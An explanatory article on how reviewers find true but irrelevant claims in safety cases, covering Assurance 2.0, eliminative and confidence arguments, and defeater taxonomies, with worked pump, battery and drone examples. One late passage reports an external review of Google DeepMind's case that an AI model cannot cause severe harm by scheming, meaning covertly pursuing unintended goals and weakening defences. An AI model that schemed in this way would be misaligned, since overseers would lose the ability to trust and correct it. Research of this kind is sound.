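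This substitution is strong. Code that ran during a test is reachable, so the remaining doubts are mostly about details, such as whether the engineers measured coverage on the version they shipped. Bloomfield and Rushby also mention using MC/DC coverage to support the claim that the code has no unintended functions. The measurement is the same and the useful claim differs by only a few words, but this substitution is weaker, because code can run during a test and do something extra that nobody thought to check.

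Even a well-supported useful claim may do little to show that the pump is safe. Suppose one of the pump's requirements sets the maximum dose too high. Engineers write tests from that requirement, the tests pass, and the coverage is complete. The program has no unreachable code, but it can still deliver a fatal dose. "Useful" here only means one step closer to the hazard than the measurement, so a reviewer has to keep following the argument upwards.

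Hafver and colleagues, several of them at the Norwegian assurance company DNV, give the example of a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs of a structure. The top claim is that the tool detects cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure close up. They replace it with a proxy, that the tool finds as many cracks in a set of test images as experts find in the same images. They suppose that the test evidence for the proxy is clear and statistically valid, but they attach the defeater that experts might find more cracks on the structure itself than in pictures of it. Nobody has answered that defeater, so they rate the top claim as uncertain. More test images would not change the rating, but sending experts to inspect the photographed structures might.

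Comparing the wording of the two claims can expose this kind of gap. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force asked its statisticians where to add armour to bombers. People had counted the bullet holes in aircraft that came back:

| Section | Bullet holes per square foot |
|---|---|
| Engine | 1.11 |
| Fuel system | 1.55 |
| Fuselage | 1.73 |
| Rest of plane | 1.80 |

The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting armour where the surviving aircraft had no holes. The fuselage had seemed the best place because it had the most holes of the parts named in the table. Every number in the table was correct, but when Bloomfield and Rushby write out the two claims, the measured claim is about damage, the useful claim is about survival, and nothing connects them. Because all the aircraft in the count had survived, the measured claim should have been that the fuselage is the part that can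 take the most damage without bringing the aircraft down.

To justify a substitution, Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to cite what they call a theory, a separate account in which specialists explain what a kind of evidence can establish and under what conditions. They illustrate the need for one with Michael Holloway's example of a father deciding whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. Tim has met the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for careful driving, and has nothing in his life that might distract him. Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether these are the most important topics and whether they are enough. They would want statistics and risk factors for young male drivers. If Tim passed his test last month, his clean record means very little. Theories can save a lot of repeated work, but a reviewer still has to check that the theory's conditions hold for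 the system in question.

### Would the result look different if the system were dangerous?

Bloomfield and Rushby borrow a tool from philosophy, called a confirmation measure, to judge how much a piece of evidence supports a useful claim. They don't simply ask how probable the claim is once the evidence is in, because people may have thought it probable already. One of the measures they recommend comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who developed it with Alan Turing during wartime codebreaking:

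log [ P(E|C) / P(E|not C) ]

P(E|C) is the probability of getting the evidence E if the claim C is true, and P(E|not C) is the probability of getting it if C is false. If the two are equal, their ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the evidence is irrelevant to the claim. The ratio also measures how much the evidence should change one's confidence in the claim, because multiplying the odds of the claim before the evidence by the ratio gives the odds afterwards.

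Here are two invented cases about the pump. The claim in both is that the risk of an insulin overdose is acceptably low, and the reviewer starts with a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1.

| Evidence (invented) | P(E\|C) | P(E\|not C) | Ratio | Probability of the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis finds no coding errors | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.54 |
| Tired nurses on a dim ward make no dosing errors in a long trial | 0.70 | 0.07 | 10 | 0.91 |

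The clean static analysis barely changes the reviewer's confidence that the pump is safe, because a dangerous pump would also pass it 80% of the time. The ward trial changes the reviewer's confidence a lot. But a developer who wants a favourable result has good reason to prefer the static analysis, because a safe pump passes it 95% of the time and fails the ward trial 30% of the time. Most pumps pass the static analysis whether or not they are safe, so a pass is easy to obtain but is weak evidence of safety.

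Static analysis is still useful, because it is much better at exposing a dangerous pump than at showing that a pump is safe. The tool has a 0.05 probability of finding errors if the pump is safe and 0.20 if it is dangerous, so finding errors lowers the reviewer's confidence that the pump is safe from 0.5 to 0.2.

Estimating P(E|not C) takes most of the work, because a pump can be dangerous in many ways. In the invented case, suppose the tool always catches a dangerous coding error and gives a clean result for 95% of other programs. A P(E|not C) of 0.80 then implies that about one in six dangerous pumps is dangerous because of a coding error. An author who thinks only of coding errors would put P(E|not C) at zero, and the same clean result would look decisive. The measure doesn't correct for causes of harm that the author has overlooked, but it does require the author to give a number that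 a reviewer can question.

Evidence can strongly support a compound claim and still be irrelevant to the part that matters. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, learning that a card drawn from a pack is an ace raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. The ace of hearts is red, but aces are equally common among red and black cards, so the ratio for "the card is red" is exactly 1. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require separate support for each part of a claim. A reviewer who meets a claim such as "the code is free of errors and the pump is safe" should split it before looking at the evidence.

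Bloomfield and Rushby also use the mathematics of confirmation to explain why repeating a check adds so little. A second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first alone, but unsurprising if the claim is also true. Once nobody doubts that the first static analysis was correct, everyone expects the same result from running the same tool on the same code again. A different kind of evidence, such as a trial with users, can add more because its result can still be surprising.

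A high ratio is not enough reason to accept a claim. In another of their examples, a medical test never misses a disease that 1% of people have, but gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. The ratio is 10, as in the ward trial, but a person who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having the disease. Good's measure tests whether evidence is relevant to a claim, not whether the claim is now probable enough to accept.

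Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors use numbers, a scale from "certain" to "very surprised", or just think through the comparison. Making numbers optional is sensible because they can be misleading. For example, they describe an expert whose confidence rises from neutral (0.5) to confident (0.9), and score the change with an older measure from the economist John Maynard Keynes, the logarithm of P(C|E)/P(C). The score is 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm", but the highest possible score when starting from 0.5 is 0.30. On Good's measure, the same change scores 0.95, close to the ward trial's 1. Anyone who sets a pass mark for evidence needs to know which measure it applies to and how confident people were at the start.

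Probability has an even smaller role in judging a whole case. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) presents a new way to calculate overall confidence, but its primary criteria are still logical soundness and the search for defeaters.

### Exploratory and exact defeaters

The diagram of an Assurance 2.0 case shows each claim, step and piece of evidence as a node. A defeater is an extra node that points to the one it challenges. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two uses of defeaters.

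An exploratory defeater records a doubt for someone to investigate. It can point to any node, and can begin as vaguely as "I think there is something wrong here". It only has to call its target into question, not contradict it. One example is the objection that the electrician's light may soon fail, which points to the sideclaim that only the current state of the bulb, switch and wiring matters. Until someone resolves the defeater, the claims that depend on that sideclaim count as unsupported.

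An exact defeater is the precise negation of the claim it points to, and it forms part of the main argument. The claim must have no other support in the diagram. The authors try to refute the defeater, and if they succeed, the claim stands. This is how Assurance 2.0 reproduces an eliminative argument:

- **Claim:** the light is OK.
  - **Exact defeater:** the light is not OK.
    - *Either* the bulb is faulty. (refuted)
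    - *Or* the switch is faulty. (refuted)
    - *Or* the wiring is faulty. (refuted)

The reasons are joined by "or" because any one of them would be enough to make the light faulty, so authors have to refute them all. The list must also be complete. "If the bulb is faulty, the light is not OK" and "the bulb is fine" don't together imply that the light is OK. Logicians call this mistake denying the antecedent, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that authors need to justify the step with care. A missing reason therefore undermines this argument just as it would an ordinary eliminative argument.

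Hafver and colleagues doubt that the distinction is needed. They argue that, under their own rules, the two kinds differ only in whether they appear among the subclaims or the sideclaims. But a reviewer can use the distinction to work out where a relevance defeater belongs. Someone who raises one concedes that the claim is true, so it can't be the negation of that claim, and a reviewer who only tries to show that claims are false will never write one. It has to be an exploratory defeater, aimed at the step above the claim or at that step's sideclaim.

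### Arguing that a system is safe, or that it is not unsafe

Bloomfield and Rushby support eliminative arguments but prefer positive ones, which establish that a system is safe rather than that it is not unsafe. These two claims are equivalent in ordinary logic but not in intuitionistic logic, which is stricter and requires a direct construction for each conclusion. Their preference is partly in the spirit of intuitionistic logic, but they do not adopt its rules.

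The preference also fits their view of what a safety case is for. They hold that developers need a nearly complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design controls them. The reasons for believing the system is safe must already be in the design, because writing a safety case can't create them. A positive argument sets out those reasons, whereas developers could refute a long list of objections and still be unable to explain what keeps the patient safe.

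Goodenough and colleagues take the opposite view, that doubts should determine the argument's structure. Someone who builds a positive case may add only a few weak defeaters at the end. Bloomfield and Rushby address this danger by telling developers to generate doubts deliberately, as a guard against confirmation bias. They also suggest that anyone struggling to support a claim try arguing for its opposite.

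They also concede that a safety case can't be argued entirely in the positive style. Most safety cases split safety into hazards, and nobody can know that the list of hazards is complete. At that step, they write, the people making the case are really arguing that they know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe.

This concession weakens the case for a purely positive argument, since the step from hazards to safety is often the most important one. The positive style explains better why a design works, but the negative style makes it easier to notice what that explanation leaves out. A reviewer who receives a positive case can get some of both benefits by rewriting the two or three steps that matter most to the worst hazard, each as an exact defeater with a list of reasons.

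People also disagree about how many of the defeaters a reviewer should see. Bloomfield et al. quote a colleague, Shankar, who says that an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate", while other reviewers want to know which objections the developers considered. Clarissa, the prototype software for Assurance 2.0, can show or hide the defeaters. Someone looking for irrelevant claims should ask to see them, because if a case records no objections to its substitution steps, it may be that nobody looked for any.

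### What the method leaves to judgement

Software can check that an Assurance 2.0 case is valid, which means that its claims and steps connect properly and that every branch ends in evidence or an explicit assumption. It doesn't interpret the claims, which people write in ordinary language, so a case made entirely of true but irrelevant claims could pass. People must judge whether each step is sound, meaning that the claims below it establish the claim above.

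Clarissa also treats every step as sound until someone attaches a defeater. Bloomfield and Rushby chose this over a box for reviewers to tick because a defeater records the reason for an objection. But a step that an expert studied for a week then looks the same as one that nobody read. Reviewers can reduce this problem by separately recording who examined each step.

Defeaters need the same kind of judgement. Bloomfield and colleagues say that a person must decide whether a defeater really affects the credibility or relevance of the node it points to. The software treats every defeater as if it does, so a foolish objection blocks the argument just as a serious one does, until someone refutes or removes it. Suppose a reviewer points the defeater "nurses may misread the screen" at the pump's static analysis. The developers may reply that this is true but has nothing to do with coding errors.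 They are right if the claim above is that the code has no statically detectable errors, but not if it is that patients won't get too much insulin. When developers and reviewers can't agree on a defeater, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that each side write out its argument about it. Both sides should first check that they are looking at the same claim.

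## Adding a confidence argument to an existing safety case

Eliminative argumentation and Assurance 2.0 both change how people write the main argument, but a reviewer who receives a finished safety case can rarely ask for it to be rewritten. A confidence argument is a separate argument for why each link in the main argument deserves belief, and authors can add it without rewriting the main argument.

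In 2011, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues proposed splitting safety cases this way in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*. They complained that authors include anything with "any possible bearing on the safety of the system", so claims about staff qualifications and tool certificates are mixed in with claims about hazards. Under their proposal, the main argument may contain only claims about the system or its parts, and each must have a direct role in the causal chain to a hazard. For example, "the pump stops when the line is blocked" stays in the main argument, while "qualified engineers tested the pump" moves to the confidence argument, where it must support a particular link. A claim that describes no part of the causal chain and supports no link must be removed, so the sorting alone eliminates some irrelevant material.

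### Three kinds of claim point

The two arguments meet at assurance claim points, which authors draw as small black squares on the links of the diagram. Each square marks an assumption in the main argument, and its label identifies the part of the confidence argument that defends that assumption. The notation is now part of the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), which defines a popular format for safety case diagrams.

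A point on an inference sits between a claim and its subclaims. Authors must give reasons to believe the subclaims are enough to establish the claim, show that they have looked for gaps in their knowledge, and explain why they can tolerate the gaps that remain. Hawkins and colleagues accept a gap if evidence against the inference is unlikely to exist or if the safety argument depends little on the matter. Suppose an author claims that a program always returns a value, but nobody has analysed the order in which its instructions can run. The author should ask how likely such an analysis is to find an endless loop.

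A point on context covers a document or definition the argument relies on, such as a list of hazards. Authors must argue that it suits its purpose and is free from errors. In Hawkins and colleagues' example, an insulin pump's "commanded" doses are those the patient requests. Some pumps take commands over Bluetooth, so the definition needs to specify whether a dose triggered by an attacker counts as commanded.

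Patrick Graydon, who co-wrote the 2011 proposal, later found a problem with these context points. His *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* (2014) describes two people reviewing different parts of a case. One thinks the hazard list only explains the words "credible hazards", while the other assumes that someone has already checked that the list is complete. As a result, nobody checks it. Graydon would use context only for definitions and put "the hazard log contains all credible hazards" into the main argument as a claim. This helps reviewers, because a missing hazard can make every other claim in the case irrelevant.

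A point on evidence sits between a claim and its evidence, such as a test report. Authors must argue separately that the evidence is trustworthy and appropriate for the claim. Hawkins and colleagues observe that trustworthiness is generally easier to argue, and they keep both headings so that authors address both.

### Trustworthy evidence that can't support the claim

Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, turn this distinction into three questions:

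1. Can this type of evidence support the claim?
2. Can this particular item of evidence support it?
3. Can people trust the item to deliver what they expect of it?

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes, so someone must already have thought of the failure. It therefore fails the first question if the claim is that engineers have found all the hazards. Integration tests fail the second question if the claim is about the structure of the code, which they don't examine. The third question covers matters such as whether the testers were competent and whether the developers tested their own work.

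If the answer to a question is no, Hawkins and Kelly tell authors to find other evidence or change the argument. If the answer is unclear, a supporting argument may settle it. For instance, if the analysed data came from somewhere other than the real system, authors could explain why the data represent that system well.

Even three good answers establish only the claim directly above the evidence. Whether that claim matters to the hazard depends on the inferences further up, so authors must defend its relevance at the point attached to an inference. Reviewers can also challenge the wrong part of the argument. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that it is "all too easy" to challenge valid evidence when the fault lies in the inference drawn from it.

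Hawkins and colleagues give this point very little attention in the original pump example. They write that arguing hazard by hazard is a widely accepted strategy, so the confidence argument for the top inference is simple to construct. They then examine the point on the pump's design document in detail, including whether the word processor might have corrupted the file. They do give the completeness of the hazard list its own point. But accepted practice is as weak a reason here as it was for the keypad, because two faults that are tolerable separately could be dangerous together.

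### An alarm that works and a battery that burns

Consider an invented battery cabinet that supplies a hospital with backup power. A charging fault can overheat a cell and start a fire. The main argument is short:

- **Claim:** the overheating hazard is controlled.
  - **Subclaim:** the monitor raises an alarm whenever its temperature reading exceeds 60°C.
    - **Evidence:** a computer-checked proof about the monitor's software.

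The confidence argument at the point on the evidence supports the claims that the proof covers the shipped version, that the model matches the hardware, and that the checking tool works. Suppose all three claims are true.

The point on the inference has to cover the step from an alarm to a controlled hazard. For the alarm to prevent a fire, the sensor must register the hot cell, someone must hear the alarm and disconnect the charger, and the cell must then stop heating, none of which the proof covers.

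Suppose a faulty charger heats a cell by 10°C a minute and the cell catches fire at 130°C. The sensor is on the cabinet wall and reads 20°C below the hottest cell, so that cell has reached 80°C when the alarm sounds. Staff then have five minutes before the fire, instead of the seven they would have if the sensor measured the cell itself. A technician arrives in two minutes during the day, but at night a guard takes eight, so the fire starts three minutes before anyone gets there.

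The reviewer should demand a confidence argument that answers at least these doubts:

| Reason the step may fail | Evidence to demand | Answer to send back |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor reads lower than the hottest cell | Temperatures inside cells across the cabinet during a charging fault | The sensor's calibration certificate |
| Nobody responds in time | Timed, unannounced drills, some of them at night | Records showing that all staff completed their training |
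| Disconnecting the charger doesn't stop the heating | Tests that disconnect cells already at 80°C | Reliability figures for the switch |
| A cell heats faster than expected | Heating rates for each known fault, including a short circuit inside a cell | An absence of complaints about a cabinet installed last month |

Everything in the last column may be true and easy to check. The absence of complaints needs particular care because authors can offer it as a sign that counter-evidence is unlikely to exist. It supports that conclusion only if enough cabinets have been running for long enough and people would have noticed and reported the problem.

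The night-time drill would show that the hazard is not under control, and a confidence argument cannot fix that. Hawkins and colleagues list four ways to deal with a gap: change the design, change how people operate the system, change the safety argument, or add evidence to the confidence argument. Here the owner could make the monitor disconnect the charger automatically. The engineers would then need a new proof, since the old one was about raising an alarm.

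The main argument should also change to include the sensor, the disconnection and the cooling of the cell as subclaims, because they are all part of the causal chain to the hazard. The confidence argument at the point on the inference then has to address only whether those subclaims cover every way a cell can overheat. A short circuit inside a cell could heat it with the charger off. The case would need evidence that this is very unlikely, or a reason it doesn't depend on that, such as a tested barrier that keeps a burning cell from igniting anything else.

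### A rationale for every step, and 127 doubts about a pump

Keeping the confidence argument separate makes the main argument short and persuasive, but the reasons to doubt it may be in a file that few people open. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński (2015), in *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments*, connect the two by attaching a "rationale" to each step of the main argument. The rationale explains why the step's premises justify its claim in that context, and the confidence argument for the step is placed beneath it. Their software can show the main argument alone, the confidence argument alone, or both.

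Many safety case diagrams have a box for justifying a step, but authors often fill it with a reason that would fit any claim of the same kind. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński want the reason to be specific, because a test method that works for one piece of software may not suit another that runs several tasks at once. In their example, the claim is that a software function works correctly, and the premise is a report of tests covering its requirements. To support the rationale linking the two, the safety case's authors would argue that the testing process is reliable, that the method is good enough for this function, and that all errors found by other tests or by operators have been fixed.

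A trial of the approach used a published safety case for the Open PCA pump, a research design for a pump that lets patients give themselves doses of painkiller. The safety part, from Kansas State University, had more than 600 elements, including 96 claims. The plan was for one person to review it from the top down and another to verify the findings. The reviewer was to record only credible doubts, and found 127.

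Jarzębowicz and Wardziński then sorted the doubts into a checklist and gave each entry's share of the total. Converting the shares to counts gives 63 doubts about inference rules, 56 about premises (subclaims or evidence), and 8 about context. The largest entry, with 22 doubts, was for rules that didn't specify all the premises they needed. Another 7 doubts were about rules that ignored a particular situation or some counter-evidence. Only 20 of the 127 were about unreliable or faulty premises, so a reviewer who just checked the premises would have missed most of the problems.

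The proportions may not hold for other safety cases. This one was an unfinished draft that seldom explained its inference rules, which gave the reviewer more reasons to doubt them. The checklist also came from this one case, and its creators wanted to validate it on real ones. How they developed it is still useful. The reviewer started with a list of five general types of defeater but soon found it more efficient to search freely, because the list was too general to apply to concrete claims.

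Resolving a sample of the doubts sometimes required a confidence argument, sometimes a change to the main argument, and sometimes both. A developer who answers every doubt by adding to the confidence argument is probably leaving faults in the main argument.

### Extra work and empty repetition

The most obvious objection is the amount of work. Hawkins and colleagues mark five claim points at the top of their pump argument and five more where they partly develop one of its five hazards. If the other four hazards needed as many, the case would have 30 points before anyone reached most of the evidence. Each point on an inference needs an argument in three parts, and each point on evidence needs two such arguments. Practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) named extra work more often than any other barrier to assessing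 confidence.

Hawkins and colleagues reply that a large case need not defend every link, and that authors should prioritise the arguments that do most to reduce risk. Some links need almost no defence. For example, splitting doses into those the patient commanded and those the patient didn't covers every dose by definition. Graydon also sees no reason to write a confidence argument where the only possible doubt is whether someone compared two lists, because any review will compare them anyway.

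Hawkins now has safety case authors start with the challenges. After developing each level of the main argument, they look for significant reasons it could fail and choose a response to each. They can rebut the challenge, change the system or the argument, add a confidence argument, add an argument about how people will operate the system, or arrange to monitor it in use. They therefore add a confidence argument only to address a particular doubt. This saves work, but a link may lack a black square because nobody thought to question it.

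The second objection is that a confidence argument may repeat the main safety argument. The battery team could write that they are confident the hazard is controlled because the monitor has a proven alarm, but that is already the main argument. Requiring them to list specific gaps makes this harder, but they can still write about process instead.

The pump example that Hawkins uses shows how little such claims may establish. Its hazard log at first omits allergic reactions to the pump's materials, a hazard already known from earlier pumps. The confidence argument for the log's completeness rests on a rigorous and clearly defined process, experienced staff and a thorough review. All of that could have been true of the process that missed the allergic reactions. The corrected log still leaves out electric shock, which the 2011 version of the example included. These are simplified teaching examples,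 but a real log could have the same gap and the same confidence argument.

A reviewer can test for repetition by crossing out every statement in the confidence argument that would probably still be true if the hazard were not under control. For the battery, this removes the proof, the calibration certificate and the training records, and leaves the night-time drills. If nothing is left, the confidence argument only repeats the main argument.

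### Choosing a method

| Method | Best suited to | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminative argumentation | One critical branch of a new or finished case | Finding and answering doubts with no natural end to the list |
| Assurance 2.0 | A new case, while the design can still change | Writing out every step and sideclaim, and training people to read them |
| Confidence argument | A finished case whose main argument is roughly right | A second argument to write and to update with the first |

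For a new case, Assurance 2.0 is usually the best choice if the developers have the resources, because they have to write down each substitution while they can still collect different evidence or redesign the product. Converting a finished case is much less attractive, because its authors would have to rebuild the whole argument and could easily carry its weak steps over into the new format.

Eliminative argumentation also works well when used from the start, because developers can use the doubts to decide which evidence to collect. It needs less apparatus than Assurance 2.0, and a reviewer can apply it to a single branch without the developers' help. The diagram soon becomes very large when the method is applied to a whole system.

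When the safety case is already finished, the reviewer should begin with the worst hazard and mark the two or three inferences that its control most depends on. The developers then write a confidence argument for those inferences alone. If they struggle to explain why one of them holds, the reviewer can draw it as an eliminative argument to find out what is missing. This option takes the least work, but it relies on the reviewer choosing the right inferences. It doesn't work if the main argument is too muddled for anyone to identify them, in which case the reviewer should send the safety case back.

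## Searching for reasons a true claim may not matter

All three methods depend on someone first thinking of the relevance defeaters. It works better to start from the harm and assume the verified claims are true than to read the safety case from top to bottom, because reading it that way leads the reviewer through the things its authors chose to measure.

### Four steps, tried on a drone

Suppose a drone carries blood samples between two hospitals 10 km apart. The hazard is that it loses power over the town and falls on someone. In this invented example, the safety case rests on three claims, all of which the authors have tested properly:

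- At 20°C, a full battery keeps the drone in the air for 30 minutes.
- The drone stays under control in winds of up to 20 km/h.
- Every component works at temperatures down to −10°C.

The search has four steps:

1. Write down the hazard and the verified claims, and treat every claim as true.
2. List the ways the harm could still happen.
3. For each of them, ask what nobody measured, and why.
4. Describe a dangerous version of the system, and ask whether it would pass the same checks.

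For the second step, the reviewer can work through a flight. The drone flies at 40 km/h, so the trip takes 15 minutes in still air and 25 minutes against a headwind of 16 km/h. A 30-minute battery covers both. Suppose the battery lasts 22.5 minutes at −5°C, which is enough in still air. On a day that cold with the same headwind, the battery runs out 1 km short of the hospital, even though all three claims are still true.

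Each entry on the list should be specific enough for someone to work through like this, because a vague doubt gives the developers nothing to investigate. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) complain in *Defeater Cards* that several published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work".

The list should also include slow routes to harm. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe a review of Google DeepMind's argument that one of its AI models couldn't cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend). They worked out their own routes to harm to compare with the developer's, and separated direct routes from "precursor" routes, which first weaken the defences. The drone's battery running out in a cold headwind is a direct route, while a precursor would be a year of uneventful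 flights, after which staff stop checking the age of the batteries.

At the third step, the reason a measurement is missing matters as much as the gap. If nobody flew the drone in a cold headwind because the firm has no refrigerated wind tunnel, the authors probably chose claims they could check, and the reviewer should look for other gaps with the same cause. Alternatively, the battery supplier may have tested for cold and the airframe team for wind, with neither responsible for testing the combination. If someone did run the test but left out the result, the reviewer should ask to see it.

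Authors can help by listing what they considered and rejected. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) examined a safety case for burying radioactive waste in Swiss clay. A panel of experts had chosen which uncertain scenarios to analyse. Greenwell and colleagues wanted the case to name some of the scenarios the panel had rejected and give the panel's reasons, because a reader could otherwise suspect that the panel had rejected an important one.

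For the fourth step, the dangerous version should cause harm in a way already on the list. A drone that falls whenever it meets a cold headwind would pass all three tests, so passing them is almost no evidence against that danger. The first test is still worth running because it would catch a drone with a ten-minute battery.

Bloomfield and Rushby's confirmation measures quantify the same comparison. Two members of Barrett's team applied them to DeepMind's evidence and found that doing so made them examine the evidence from different angles, but that the outputs were not directly useful. The team reported verbal grades from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation" because the probabilities were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. A reviewer with little time can ask the question without calculating the measures.

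The three claims are meant to support the conclusion that the drone won't lose power in flight. The search has now found a relevance defeater for that step: "unless cold and a headwind together drain the battery before the drone arrives".

### Asking for a time it failed

Reviewers also have to question people, and the wording of their questions affects what they learn. Suppose a reviewer asks the drone's operations manager, "Is the battery check done before each flight?" The manager knows there is a procedure and a signed form, and truthfully says yes, which gives the reviewer one more claim to check. If the reviewer instead asks a technician, "Can you think of a time a drone took off with a bad battery?", the technician may remember a morning in January when the charger had tripped overnight and the form was already signed.

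The first question is about whether an activity took place, so people can answer it without thinking about the hazard. To answer the second, they have to search their memory for an event. Its wording implies that failures happen, so describing one feels less like a confession. The remembered event also comes with details, such as the weather or who was on shift, which may point to a cause missing from the safety case. BlackBerry QNX has used inverted questions like this in its safety work.

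An answer of "no" has the same weakness as the absence of complaints about the battery cabinet, and people may also say "no" because they fear blame. Greenwell and colleagues consider it a fallacy to support a claim by citing a lack of evidence against it, unless someone has searched thoroughly for that evidence. So the reviewer should ask several people, ask about near misses too, and find out how many flights their memories cover.

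When a system has little history, the reviewer can look for failures elsewhere. DeepMind's argument relied on the premise that people working under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues found two counter-examples outside AI. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, access to a powerful system and a failure of ordinary controls were enough to cause the harm.

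Reviewers should test their counter-examples as strictly as they test the claims. Barrett and colleagues defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital lost a little over $460 million, so it doesn't qualify. The CrowdStrike outage qualifies because it caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. One sound counter-example is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen.

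### A list of fallacies from real safety cases

A list of known flaws can prompt doubts that an unstructured search has missed. Greenwell and colleagues wrote their list for safety engineers with no training in logic. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people could follow without expert knowledge of the field. Two of the researchers then read each argument separately, marked faulty reasoning, and agreed on a combined list.

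Two of the cases came from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. One supported a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft, and the other was a preliminary study of a single safety case for the whole of its members' airspace. The third was the Swiss waste case. Greenwell and colleagues used headings from a logic textbook by T. Edward Damer, who defines relevance fallacies as premises with no bearing on the truth of the claim they are meant to support. They gave the relevance share only for the vertical separation case, but the same headings can be applied to their other tallies:

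| Safety case | Flaws found | Relevance flaws | Found by both readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 29 | 20 | 4 |
| Whole airspace | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| Swiss waste store | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The vertical separation case illustrates these flaws. One of its claims was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of the flight crew training was valid. Four premises supported it, but only one concerned validity. The other three were that various aspects of the training programme had been specified. A reviewer could confirm those three by reading the specification and still not know whether the training would teach pilots what they needed.

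The relevance flaws were less varied than the figure of 20 out of 29 suggests. Sixteen of the 20 were cases of "using the wrong reasons", and 15 of those repeated the same inference. Counting that inference once leaves 6 relevance flaws out of 15. That is still a large share, but it comes from nine pages of one safety case.

The finished list has 33 fallacies in eight groups: circular reasoning, diversionary arguments, fallacious appeals, mathematical fallacies, unsupported assertions, anecdotal arguments, omission of key evidence, and linguistic fallacies. Two of these are the best places to start looking for irrelevant claims. Diversionary arguments contain so much irrelevant material that it may distract the reader from a weakly supported claim. Fallacious appeals, such as appeals to common practice, novelty or money, offer an irrelevant authority, concept or comparison as evidence.

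Three entries from other groups are also useful. An unrepresentative sample can give a true result about the wrong conditions. Oversimplification means citing evidence from a model without showing that the model corresponds to the system. Fallacious composition means concluding that a whole is safe because its parts are safe, without considering how they interact. Both readers found this fallacy in the whole airspace study, which argued region by region but didn't consider what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region. The drone's separate tests for cold and wind have the same fault.

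Greenwell and colleagues sensibly dropped Damer's "relevance" heading from the finished list because a reader has to know what is wrong with an argument before looking under that heading, whereas anyone can see that an argument uses statistics or appeals to an authority. But they also left out "drawing the wrong conclusion", which they had found three times in the vertical separation case. Someone reviewing for relevance should add it back.

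### Seven categories of doubt

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) provides a newer list that covers more than logic. It sorts defeaters into seven categories: logical fallacies, the context of use, the validity of evidence, requirements, the structure of the system, deliberate attacks, and uncertainty. Gohar and colleagues searched two decades of publications for safety arguments with recorded defeaters and found six, from 10 papers, including their own work on small drones.

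The logical fallacies category has 18 entries and restores Damer's relevance heading, which has four of them. Some entries in the evidence and requirements categories can also expose a claim that is true but irrelevant. The examples in the table come from Gohar and colleagues, and the last column has a suggested question for each.

| Entry | Example | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to improper authority (relevance) | NASA has certified the drone | Does this body assess the thing that could go wrong? |
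| Red herring (relevance) | Staff use the newest-looking battery | Would a dangerous battery look any different? |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion (relevance) | The drone receives a signal on the ground, so it will in the air | Where was the test, and where would the harm happen? |
| Using the wrong reasons (relevance) | The drone is safe because its camera has a high resolution | What else must work for this to prevent the harm? |
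| Inadequate metrics (evidence) | The figure for the maximum safe wind ignores the ageing of the airframe | What can change without changing this number? |
| Testing and validation (evidence) | The wind tests didn't include turbulence | Which conditions did the testers leave out? |
| Missing requirements (requirements) | The self-diagnostics don't check the radio | What could fail without breaking any requirement? |

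The example about NASA is false as well as irrelevant, since NASA doesn't certify the airframes of small drones. The others could all be true.

Gohar and colleagues don't report how many defeaters fell into each category, so a reviewer can't learn from the taxonomy which kind is most common. Many of its other entries are causes of failure, such as a battery coming loose, rather than flaws in an argument. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) ask whether such a search for defeaters adds to ordinary safety analysis or replaces it, and at what cost. If the developers have already done a good hazard analysis, the reviewer will gain more from the entries on relevance, evidence and requirements than from those on causes of failure.

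There is no good evidence that either list improves reviews. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials with students and engineers. Gohar and colleagues left user studies for later, and they warn that fixed categories may limit people's creativity, especially when a defeater is new. It is therefore safer to start from the hazard and search freely before using the lists.

### Who should do the searching

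The people who write a safety case know the system best, and only they know which tests they considered and dropped. But they also chose the claims, so they are badly placed to notice that one of them doesn't matter, and they have a stake in the outcome. *Defeater Cards*, by Gohar and colleagues, warns of "defeater hacking", in which people omit, misclassify or select defeaters to make a case look robust. For example, the drone's makers could raise and answer a dozen doubts about the calibration of their thermometers without ever mentioning a headwind.

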